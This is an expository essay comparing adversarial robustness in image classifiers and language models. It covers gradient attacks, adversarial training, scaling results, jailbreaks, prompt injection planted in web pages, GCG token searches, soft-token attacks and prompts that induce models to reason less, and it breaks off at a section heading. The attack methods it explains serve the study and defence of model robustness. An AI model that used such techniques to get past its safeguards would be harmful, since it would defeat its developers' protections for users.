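# Why adversarial robustness might differ between text generators and image classifiers

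## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct or acceptable outputs when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it most closely in image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. They have known since about 2013 that a change too small for a person to see can make a classifier choose the wrong category, and they have not solved the problem. Large language models, the text generators behind chatbots, have a comparable weakness. A user who words a request in the right way can often obtain material that the developer trained the model to withhold. People who have worked on both problems disagree about whether the text version is easier to fix.

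*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, June 2024) is a prominent statement of the hopeful view. It presents a defense that disrupts a language model's internal processing when the model begins to produce harmful content. Zou, Phan and colleagues write in the abstract that robustness in standalone image recognition "remains an open challenge", but that their method lets a larger multimodal system (a language model that also accepts pictures) withstand images that an attacker has tuned to draw harmful text out of it. Dan Hendrycks, the last-named author, made a more general claim in forum comments posted as Dan H. He wrote that "jailbreak robustness is looking easier than expected" and that this was affecting his priorities. In an earlier comment, he called robustness for language models "much more tractable" and progress in vision "extraordinarily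 slow".

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, an ICML paper from Anthropic and ETH Zurich. They argue that the problems of language models are "harder to define, solve and evaluate" than the earlier image problems, and warn that another decade of work may produce nothing of substance. They summarize the hopeful argument, that a developer need only stop certain outputs whatever the input, but find it unpersuasive.

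Neither side thinks image classifiers are robust to adversarial attacks. Nicholas Carlini, one of the four, reckoned in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that the field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. The dispute is about text generators and, in part, about what to compare. Zou and colleagues concede that circuit breakers would do nothing for someone who used the same multimodal model as an image classifier, because no category label is harmful in itself. Their abstract therefore compares success at preventing one kind of failure with a lack of success at preventing another, not two models at the same task.

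### What the models take in and put out

An image classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers. In an ordinary 8-bit file, each is a whole number from 0 to 255. The classifier passes these numbers through a series of layers, which multiply and add them and apply nonlinear functions, to produce a score for each category. It then chooses the category with the highest score as the label.

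Let $x$ be the image, $y$ its correct label, and $\theta$ the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the model's scores fit the correct label. Training changes $\theta$ in small steps to reduce the average loss over many labeled images.

A program first splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand. The model's first layer turns each token into an embedding, a vector of real numbers, and each later layer computes new vectors from the previous ones. Researchers call these inner vectors the model's representations or activations. The model then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each step therefore has the form of a classification,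 with every token in the vocabulary as a category. But an answer of three hundred tokens takes three hundred steps, and whether the answer is a failure usually depends on the whole passage.

A multimodal model adds a component that turns a picture into vectors the language model can process along with the embedded text. An attacker can then manipulate the pixels as well as the text, which is why a paper about chatbots could bring up image recognition.

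*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides AI systems into predictive ones, such as classifiers, and generative ones. It lists "evasion", the attack on a trained classifier through its inputs, under predictive systems and prompt injection under generative ones. The term "adversarial input" covers both and means an input deliberately chosen to make a model fail. In vision, it is usually called an "adversarial example".

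### How a gradient finds an adversarial image

Training a classifier and attacking it use the same calculation. Carlini summarized this in the talk as "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." The calculation finds a gradient, which, for a quantity that depends smoothly on many numbers, lists how fast the quantity rises as each number increases. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters and changes the parameters to lower the loss. An attacker who has the finished model keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

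Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the shortest version of the method. Their fast gradient sign method adds to the image the perturbation

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

The attack moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. On GoogLeNet, a strong classifier of the time, an $\epsilon$ of 0.007 changed the label, though a person could not see the difference. That $\epsilon$ corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. On small color photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, with a larger $\epsilon$ of 0.1, one network got 87.15% of the altered images wrong and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%.

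Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such a small change matters with a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, every move increases the total, which rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 150,528 inputs and an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, the rise is about 1,050 times the average weight, although no single input has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because its increases and decreases cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the argument to hold, and they took the success of this crude method as evidence.

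Most later work uses a more patient attack, projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes and $\alpha$ is the step length. The attacker takes a small step in a direction that increases the loss. If the step goes too far, the projection $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. Repeating this many times from several random starting points usually finds images with much higher loss than a single step does. A token has no neighbor 0.007 away, so the method has to be changed before it can be used on text.

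### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose in which the user gives the model a role to play or approaches the subject over many turns of conversation. For others, a search program assembles a string that reads as gibberish.

In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the text steers the model into acting against its user. This matters most for agents, which are models that can send messages or run tools, because the attacker's aim is then an action such as forwarding private data. Rando and colleagues call this attack prompt injection, while Vassilev and colleagues call it indirect prompt injection and classify it separately from direct prompting attacks.

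Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ from adversarial images in where the attacker starts. An image attacker starts with a picture that has a true label and must keep the altered version close to it, because otherwise the classifier's new label might not be a mistake. Someone writing a jailbreak starts with something they want from the model and can type anything that gets it, with no original text to stay close to. Prompt injections fall in between, because the attacker controls only part of what the model reads but can word that part freely.

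### Threat models and scores

A claim that a model is robust is meaningless without a threat model, which specifies the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They point out that without one, a claim of defense is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could change a classifier's output from "cat" to "dog" by replacing the cat in the photograph with a dog.

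An attacker on an image classifier usually tries to cause any wrong label, or sometimes one particular wrong label. A perturbation bound limits how much the attacker can change the image, by requiring the altered image $x'$ to satisfy $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$ for some measure of distance $D$. A common choice of $\epsilon$ is 8/255 per pixel value, meaning that no value may move by more than 8 of its 255 steps. Real attackers wouldn't follow such a rule, but Carlini and colleagues defend it as a necessary test, arguing that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. For jailbreaks, researchers almost always let the attacker submit any text, and some also let the attacker retrain the model.

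An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box to black-box. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works, because a method rarely stays secret for long. Cryptographers have followed this rule since the nineteenth century.

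These details can make two results hard to compare. In their image test, Zou and colleagues gave a white-box attacker a bound of 32/255, four times the common one, and 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent, which is generous by the standards of image classification. But the altered image had to make the model comply with a harmful request in running text, a more demanding goal than causing a wrong label.

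An adaptive attack is designed using knowledge of the defense under test, and Carlini and colleagues consider results against non-adaptive attacks to be of very limited value. Carlini's talk describes a defense, published at a leading security conference, that classified 92% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. When Carlini ran the attack that the defense's developers had supplied, accuracy on the sample rose to about 100%, which meant that the attack was changing the pixels in the wrong direction. Carlini changed one character in the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

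These tests use two kinds of score. Robust accuracy, the measure for classifiers, is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly under the strongest attack tried. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% on CIFAR-10 for their hardened network against a white-box attacker, which has access to the network. Against weaker attackers without that access, the same network scored more than 64%. Only the first figure is a useful guide to the worst case.

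Attack success rate, the measure for language models, is the share of attempted goals on which an attack makes the model fail. It depends on the attack at least as much as on the model. Zou and colleagues tested a range of attacks on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, a small open model with ordinary refusal training. Without an attack, the model complied with 57.8% of the requests. Translating the requests into other languages lowered that to 34.1%, while supplying the opening words of the model's answer raised it to 95.0%.

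Attack success rate and robust accuracy measure different things, so an attack success rate of 10% does not correspond to a robust accuracy of 90%. A classifier's robust accuracy includes its mistakes on unaltered images, which can be many. It also counts an input as lost if any of the attacks tested breaks it, whereas an attack success rate normally describes one attack. Several attacks with low success rates can succeed on different goals, and so together succeed on more goals than any one of them does. Scoring also differs, because a wrong label is easy to identify but someone has to judge whether a paragraph was harmful.

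### What "easier to harden" can mean

Someone who says language models are easier to harden than image classifiers may mean that fewer adversarial inputs exist, that they are harder to find, or that the failures they cause are easier to catch. One of these can be true while another is false, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that fewer adversarial inputs exist is the strongest and the hardest to establish. Ordinary testing provides little evidence for it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion uses. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random, may find it directly. Rarity alone also gives little protection, because an attacker needs only one input that works. The best evidence is a proof. For some image classifiers, researchers can compute a certified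 radius, a distance from the original picture within which no attack can succeed. Without a proof, they can search intensively for successful attacks. Mądry and colleagues started projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that the search was getting close to the worst available image, though they acknowledge that there could be isolated worse images that the method can't find.

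Adversarial inputs can become harder to find without becoming fewer. Some defenses for classifiers distort the gradient, so an attacker who follows it fails to find adversarial images that still exist. Carlini and colleagues call this gradient masking and describe how an attacker who suspects it can get around it by querying the model or using a different loss. For a deployed chatbot, though, the developer may care largely about how difficult the search is. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported for the UK AI Security Institute that testers had broken every system they tried, but that for some models the time needed had grown from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, measures the difficulty in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes its tests of four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of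 Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not broken. The safeguards that survived in July 2026 resisted that search at that level of spending, but nobody has shown that no successful attack existed.

Hendrycks and the 2026 position paper by Rando and colleagues seem to disagree less once the difficulty of finding an attack is separated from whether one exists. A critic of circuit breakers had put the chance that someone would find a good text-only jailbreak within three months at 80%. Hendrycks, writing as Dan H, replied that even holding out for more than a day would be "a tremendous advance", and added that the team had itself found a jailbreak by hand after about a week of trying. His claim is about how hard it is to find a jailbreak. Rando and colleagues allow that newer models may generally be harder to attack than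 their predecessors, but they deny that the worst case has improved much. That is closer to a claim about which attacks exist, so he and they could both be right. When an audience member asked Carlini whether text might be easier to defend than images, he said that it might well be, because there are far fewer possible inputs, but that nobody would be able to tell. He could check a defense for an image classifier in two days and knew of no one who could do the same for a language model.

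Failures may also be easier to catch in text generators, even if they are common and take little effort to cause. When a classifier labels a cat as guacamole, the error can't be detected from the label alone, because the same label would be correct for another picture. Instructions for making a weapon can be recognized without seeing the prompt that produced them. A developer can therefore check the text as it comes out, or the model's representations while it writes, and stop the answer partway. If an attack makes the model fail half the time and the check stops 98% of those failures, one attempt in a hundred gets through. That figure assumes the attacker is unaware of the check. An attacker who knows about it will look for inputs that defeat both the model and the check, so the 98% has to be measured again against that attacker.

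## Adversarial training and scale in image classifiers and language models

The fairest way to compare image classifiers with language models is to give both the same defense and measure how much it helps. Adversarial training is a good choice because it has produced nearly all the best robustness results on images, and researchers have since tried it on text. It trains a model on adversarial inputs found during training, so the attacks change as the model does.

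### How adversarial training works

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of labeled images, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, $\delta$ is a change to the image, and $\mathcal{S}$ is, as before, the set of permitted changes. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on unaltered images, while adversarial training lowers the average of the highest loss an attacker could cause on each image. If this highest loss were close to zero on every image, no permitted change could fool the model.

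Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it. For each image in a batch, the program runs a short attack from a random starting point within the bound. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of projected gradient descent, each of size 2/255. One starting point per image was enough because the program returns to each image many times during training and picks a new starting point each time.

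The outer update is ordinary training on the altered images. The program holds the perturbations fixed, keeps the original labels and adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss. Each update changes the network slightly, so the program searches again for perturbations that raise the loss on the next batch.

It isn't obvious that this update makes progress on the real objective, because changing $\theta$ also changes which perturbation is worst. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization. Let $\phi(\theta)$ be the highest loss that any permitted change can cause on one image, and let $\delta^*$ be the change that causes it. Under suitable conditions,

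$$\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y),$$

so the program can treat $\delta^*$ as fixed while it computes the gradient. Roughly, a slight shift in the worst perturbation hardly alters the loss near its peak. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact worst case, and deep networks supply neither. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

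Adversarial training works poorly when the search for adversarial examples during training is weak. A network trained using the one-step fast gradient sign method with a large bound fitted the narrow set of images that method produces and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. Training can also fail when the network is too small. Some small networks that could learn the ordinary task gave every image the same label when trained against projected gradient descent. A boundary that keeps a whole box around each image on the correct side has to bend more than one that only separates the images, and a small network can't represent it.

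Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images even in the widest network in the CIFAR-10 experiments, from 95.2% after ordinary training to 87.3%. It raised that network's robust accuracy to 46%.

### Nine years of results on images

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues track results since then in *RobustBench*. They test each submitted classifier with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lower its score if someone finds a stronger attack. They exclude models that use randomness or have no usable gradients, because of the risk of gradient masking. The figures below combine the CIFAR-10 leaderboard as of April 2026 with the project's list of downloadable ImageNet models. ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand categories, and its usual bound is half that of CIFAR-10.

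| Images and bound | Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best listed | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best listed (Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

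Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. The best score on RobustBench rose from 44% to almost 60% with papers published in 2019, and to about 66% in October 2020. Another eight points took until 2024, and the 2024 network still led in April 2026. Another entry seemed to beat it with 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to that entry's unusual layer lowered its score to 73.10%.

On ImageNet, scale can achieve more than the list shows. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, cites 2024 work by Wang and colleagues that reached 71% at the same bound and 83.9% on unaltered images. That model had about a billion parameters, trained on about five billion examples, and improved on earlier work by more than ten percentage points.

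*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture and finds that adversarial training substantially reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The table doesn't show this loss because the ordinary ImageNet model in it is a much older design than the best robust model, which scores higher on unaltered images.

The protection is also specific to the kind of change used in training. In an example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary classifier correctly labeled 74.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures covered in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained ones correctly labeled between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is a bad case, and adversarial training does help on average across the blurs, noise and weather effects in the same collection. But the training objective doesn't rule out such cases, because the set $\mathcal{S}$ contains small changes to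 each pixel and no fog.

### The predicted ceiling

The network that leads the CIFAR-10 list came out of an attempt to find out whether the problem was simply a lack of scale. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 itself is too small for this, so they used between 5 and 100 million artificial images in its style, generated at several levels of realism. They then fitted a formula of the kind that researchers use to predict how language models improve with size:

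$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, and $E$ is the loss that would remain even if both were unlimited. In their version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the artificial images are.

According to the formula, earlier teams had trained networks too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues used it to beat the previous record by about a point with the same training compute and a network less than a third the size, and then reached 73.71% with more compute. The formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited and perfectly realistic images. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000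 high-end processors. The record network had used a little over $10^{21}$, so the prediction extends the trend across nearly nine orders of magnitude and could easily be wrong in its details.

They also tested whether people do better than their best network, which mislabeled 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labeled the altered versions of those images. Their average accuracy over the full test set was 90.46%, assuming they would have labeled the other 7,371 images correctly. That figure is suggestive because it is close to the predicted ceiling, but three colleagues are a small sample. The test also doesn't measure how people would do against attacks aimed at them, because the perturbations targeted the network.

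Some of the human errors came from flawed test images. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had erased the object or turned it into something else. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong label. Such images are a poor test of robustness because the object a model is supposed to identify is no longer visible. With the invalid images removed, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The test therefore accounts for part of the apparent failure on CIFAR-10, but a gap of 17 points remains on images that people can still recognize.

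### The same defense on text

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest equivalent for text. They used two families of open language models, Pythia (classifiers from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). For most of the experiments, they replaced the part of the model that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, then trained the resulting classifier on 20,000 examples of a task. Since these classifiers don't generate text, the study is a weak guide to chatbots. It is a good comparison with image classifiers, because both kinds of model choose labels and wrong labels are easy to count.

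The six tasks were recognizing spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, judging which of two chatbot answers was more helpful, judging which of two was less harmful, checking whether two passwords matched, and saying which of two words was longer. A seventh test measured whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests.

Each attack added a short run of tokens to the end of the text. The simplest tried random tokens until one set worked or the budget ran out. Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, is a white-box attack that uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens and keeps the best of those it tries. BEAST needs no gradients and builds the addition one token at a time. Howe and colleagues made sure the additions left the correct label unchanged, by design in two tasks and by checking samples in the others. This avoids the difficulty Bartoldson and colleagues found with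 altered images.

Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger chat models were steadily harder to break, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the models' existing safety training. For jailbreaks in general, the relationship may even be reversed. Zaremba and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis in which models with more pretraining compute tended to be less robust.

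Adversarial training quickly made language models harder to attack in experiments by Howe and colleagues. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 attacks, successful or not, to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of that pool and clean text. After five rounds, or about a thousand attacked texts, GCG's success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. With more rounds on the spam task, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unattacked text usually held steady or improved, whereas adversarial training usually lowers image classifiers' accuracy on unaltered images.

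Unlike most jailbreak figures, these rates can be converted into robust accuracy, because Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly beforehand. If a spam filter is right 98% of the time without an attack, and GCG causes errors on 5% of the texts it classified correctly, its robust accuracy against GCG is $0.98 \times 0.95$, or about 93%. The best CIFAR-10 network, trained on hundreds of millions of images, has a robust accuracy of 74%.

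That comparison overstates the text models' robustness, because the attacker could only add ten tokens at the end. When Howe and colleagues placed the attack 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or not at all. When they placed it at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Moving the attack makes little difference to a human reader. Protection did carry over from GCG to BEAST, a weaker attack that is also placed at the end of the text.

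Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more total compute, because each round costs more. The attacker's compute matters as well. GCG's success rate kept rising smoothly as it ran for longer, against both hardened and unhardened models. Howe and colleagues therefore asked how much an attacker must spend to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender spends more on training. On spam, the relation for each model size was close to

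$$C_{\text{attack}} \propto C_{\text{defense}}^{\,s}, \qquad s < 1.$$

If $s$ were one half, doubling the compute used for defense would force the attacker to use only about 1.4 times as much as before. So at any fixed model size, the attacker gains when both sides double their compute. The curves shifted in the defender's favor as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking a large enough model might eventually take more compute than defending it. None of the models they tested had reached that point, and the estimate assumes that the attacker stays within the threat model used in training.

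### Training on embeddings

Generating attacked texts with GCG is expensive because tokens are discrete and the program has to try many replacements. A developer can avoid the token search by attacking the embeddings instead. The training program adds a small perturbation to them before passing them on to the next layer. Since embeddings are made of real numbers, the inner search becomes projected gradient descent again:

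$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\epsilon} L(\theta, e(x)+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $e(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings and $y$ is the answer the model should give, such as a refusal. Training must also include harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model could do well on the harmful requests by refusing everything.

Xhonneux and colleagues proposed training of this kind in 2024. Howe and colleagues mention it and training that perturbs deeper layers as ways to produce attacked examples with less compute than GCG. They suggest this might shift the balance toward the defender, but leave the experiment to later work.

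It is less clear than in vision why such training should protect against real attacks. An image attack at 8/255 lies within the set of changes used to train a classifier at 8/255. In a language model, replacing a token may move its embedding well outside the small region covered by $\epsilon$, and adding tokens to the end lengthens the sequence, which no perturbation of the existing vectors can do. If the model resists these attacks, what it learned from small perturbations must carry over to larger and different changes. A larger $\epsilon$ covers more real tokens, but it also makes the model use capacity on vectors that no text can produce.

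Zaremba and colleagues attacked OpenAI's o1 models with "soft tokens", freely chosen vectors inserted where embeddings would normally go. When the vectors were unconstrained, a few of them raised the attack's success rate almost to 100%, and their length grew to more than a thousand times that of an ordinary embedding. Even when the researchers capped the length at the ordinary average, one optimized vector lay relatively far from the embedding of any real token. Ordinary users, who can only type text, can't submit such inputs. A model that fails badly under an embedding attack might therefore still resist text attacks well, so embedding attacks are a severe test but a poor estimate of everyday risk.

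### Longer reasoning as a defense

All adversarial training requires the developer to choose in advance which attacks to train against. For images, researchers agree on a bound on how much an attack may change the image. For language models, nobody can list every way of wording a jailbreak. Developers usually train against known attacks while attackers find new ones, which Zaremba and colleagues compare to a game of "whack-a-mole". They tested whether more reasoning could defend a model without a list of attacks. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can adjust how much they write. Zaremba and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and did no adversarial training on the tasks they tested.

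Several of the tests used arithmetic problems. Each prompt also contained a block of text that the attacker controlled and the model was told to ignore. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the block with many examples of the wrong behavior. More examples made the attack more effective, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. The decline was not always steady, because a model that reasoned very little sometimes failed to multiply by seven as the attacker wanted. In those cases, a little more reasoning helped the attacker at first.

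Prompt injection gave similar results. Zaremba and colleagues had the model answer a factual question from a web page where they had planted instructions to output a particular word. In most settings, longer reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero. Longer reasoning also helped against soft tokens on nearly all the arithmetic tasks, although attacks with enough soft tokens still worked at every level of reasoning tested.

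On a fixed collection of 35 known jailbreaks and 60 prohibited requests, scores improved almost continuously with more reasoning. But Zaremba and colleagues found little evidence of improvement against another language model that rewrote each request up to 25 times in response to the target's answers, and this attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts. They attribute this to the scoring, because the attacker often removed the harmful purpose from a request and asked for related general information. The automatic grader still counted the answer as a failure, even though the model's policy might allow it. This resembles the invalid images on CIFAR-10, because in both cases the attacker can succeed by changing what the correct response is. But a person seeking harmful information may be satisfied with an answer to the innocent version, so developers can't simply discard these cases as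 Bartoldson and colleagues did with the unreadable images.

More reasoning was still useful against human testers, but it helped much less than on arithmetic, where attack success rates were near zero. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. On average, they needed 11.0 attempts for a success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had worked at one level succeeded 36% of the time when reused at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

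Longer reasoning generally improves ordinary performance as well as robustness, whereas adversarial training tends to reduce an image classifier's ordinary accuracy. But attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues tested a prompt that induced models to reason less, and it weakened o1-mini considerably more than o1-preview. A monitor could flag unusually short reasoning.

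Later work narrowed the claim. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, more robust, but only if the attacker has no access to the reasoning. When the intermediate steps were exposed, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This may be because each additional step is another place where harmful material can appear, even if the final answer is a refusal.

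*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. It finds that models which are already fairly robust gain the most, and that model size does not explain the pattern. If this is right, reasoning works better as an addition to adversarial training than as a replacement for it, and even light training on attacked data should make each extra unit of reasoning more helpful. It might also explain why o1 did well on the tasks tested without adversarial training, if its general training had already made it fairly robust.

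### Whether the trends differ in kind

The spam filters look far easier to harden than the CIFAR-10 networks. They reached a higher robust accuracy with a tiny fraction of the data and lost no accuracy on clean inputs. Differences between the tests could explain much of this. A CIFAR-10 attacker may alter all 3,072 numbers in an image and aim for any of nine wrong labels, while the spam attacker could only add ten tokens in one place and had only one wrong label to aim for. The text models had also been trained on hundreds of billions of tokens before adversarial training began, so they only had to adapt existing abilities, whereas the image networks had to learn to classify images and resist attacks at the same time. When the attacker moved the added tokens to the front of the text, the filters showed much the same weakness as image classifiers do on foggy images.

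Image and text attacks more likely differ in how much they improve with extra computation. On images, projected gradient descent soon stops finding much stronger attacks. Raising it from 7 steps to 20 reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network from 50.0% to 45.8%, and the loss then levels off. On text, GCG kept improving throughout the range that Howe and colleagues tested. An image robustness score is therefore fairly close to the worst case within its perturbation bound, while a text score applies to a particular amount of attack computation and would fall with more. We can't determine from success rates alone whether this is because adversarial texts are rarer or because the available search methods are poor.

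Longer reasoning can improve robustness on images as well as text. Zaremba and colleagues also tested a multimodal version of o1 on images perturbed by up to 16/255, and it classified more of them correctly when it reasoned for longer. The images were a static set optimized against Google's Bard, which made them a much weaker test than a white-box attack on o1. The result still suggests that the benefit depends on a model's ability to reason rather than on the type of input.

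On current evidence, the trends differ mainly in what researchers measured. To show a difference in kind, researchers would need to give one pretrained multimodal model the same binary question in images and in text, adversarially train it equally against attacks on both, and run each attack until it stopped improving. The last condition is the hard one to meet for text attacks.

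## Discrete text and continuous pixels

More compute keeps improving text attacks partly because the attacker has to work with whole tokens. A pixel value can rise by one step out of 255, but changing a token means replacing it with a different one. This discreteness might protect a language model by removing adversarial inputs, if the ones that would work fall in the gaps between real tokens. Or it might leave many of them but make them hard to find, in which case the protection would last until someone built a better search.

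An ordinary image file is also discrete, but this barely hinders an attacker. The 256 levels of a pixel value are ordered and close together, so the attacker can treat a pixel as continuous, follow the gradient and round at the end. Token numbers have no useful order. Embeddings place some tokens closer together than others, but about fifty thousand points leave a space of several thousand dimensions almost entirely empty.

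### Why gradients predict small changes better than swaps

Suppose an attacker moves an input vector $e$ by $d$ and uses the gradient to predict the new loss. If the loss is smooth and $M$ is a limit on how sharply it curves, then

$$\big|\,L(e+d) - L(e) - \nabla L(e)\cdot d\,\big| \;\leq\; \frac{M}{2}\,\|d\|^2.$$

The left side is the error in the gradient's prediction of the new loss. Halving the step halves the predicted change but cuts the limit on the error to a quarter. An image attacker can therefore make the prediction more reliable by taking smaller steps, computing a new gradient after each one.

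An attacker who swaps tokens can't shorten the step. If the current token has embedding $e_i$ and its replacement has embedding $e_v$, the step is $d = e_v - e_i$, and the vocabulary fixes its length. The loss may fall and then rise again over that distance, and the gradient at the starting point contains no information about the later rise.

Token searches still use the gradient to shortlist replacements. The program computes the gradient at each position and takes its dot product with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the most negative products should lower the loss most, if the linear prediction holds. The program then has to run the model on these candidates to measure the actual loss.

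*TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies another weakness in this ranking. A dot product can be large because the replacement lies in the right direction or just because it is far away. The shortlist can therefore favor distant replacements that are poorly aligned with the desired direction, and the linear prediction is least reliable at long distances.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, directly measured how useful the shortlist is. They were searching for short prompts that strongly activate one chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, rather than for jailbreaks. But they used the same gradient ranking as GCG, the token search that Howe and colleagues ran against their spam filters. For 50 features, they replayed earlier searches and tried two sets of new swaps. One set came from the top 1,024 tokens in the gradient ranking, and the other from tokens to which the model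 assigned high probability at that point in the text.

Within the gradient's shortlist, better-ranked swaps were hardly more likely to improve the prompt than worse-ranked ones, although they included more of the biggest improvements. Many of the helpful swaps in the other set had poor gradient ranks, and the worst-ranked of these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, better-ranked swaps improved the prompt more often. The gradient is therefore useful for ruling out most of the vocabulary, but it ranks the remaining tokens poorly.

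Chance also affected the results more than it does with images. Runs from the same starting prompt typically ended with activations that differed by a fifth of the feature's highest value on ordinary text, whereas Mądry and colleagues had found little such variation on images.

### The cost of a search

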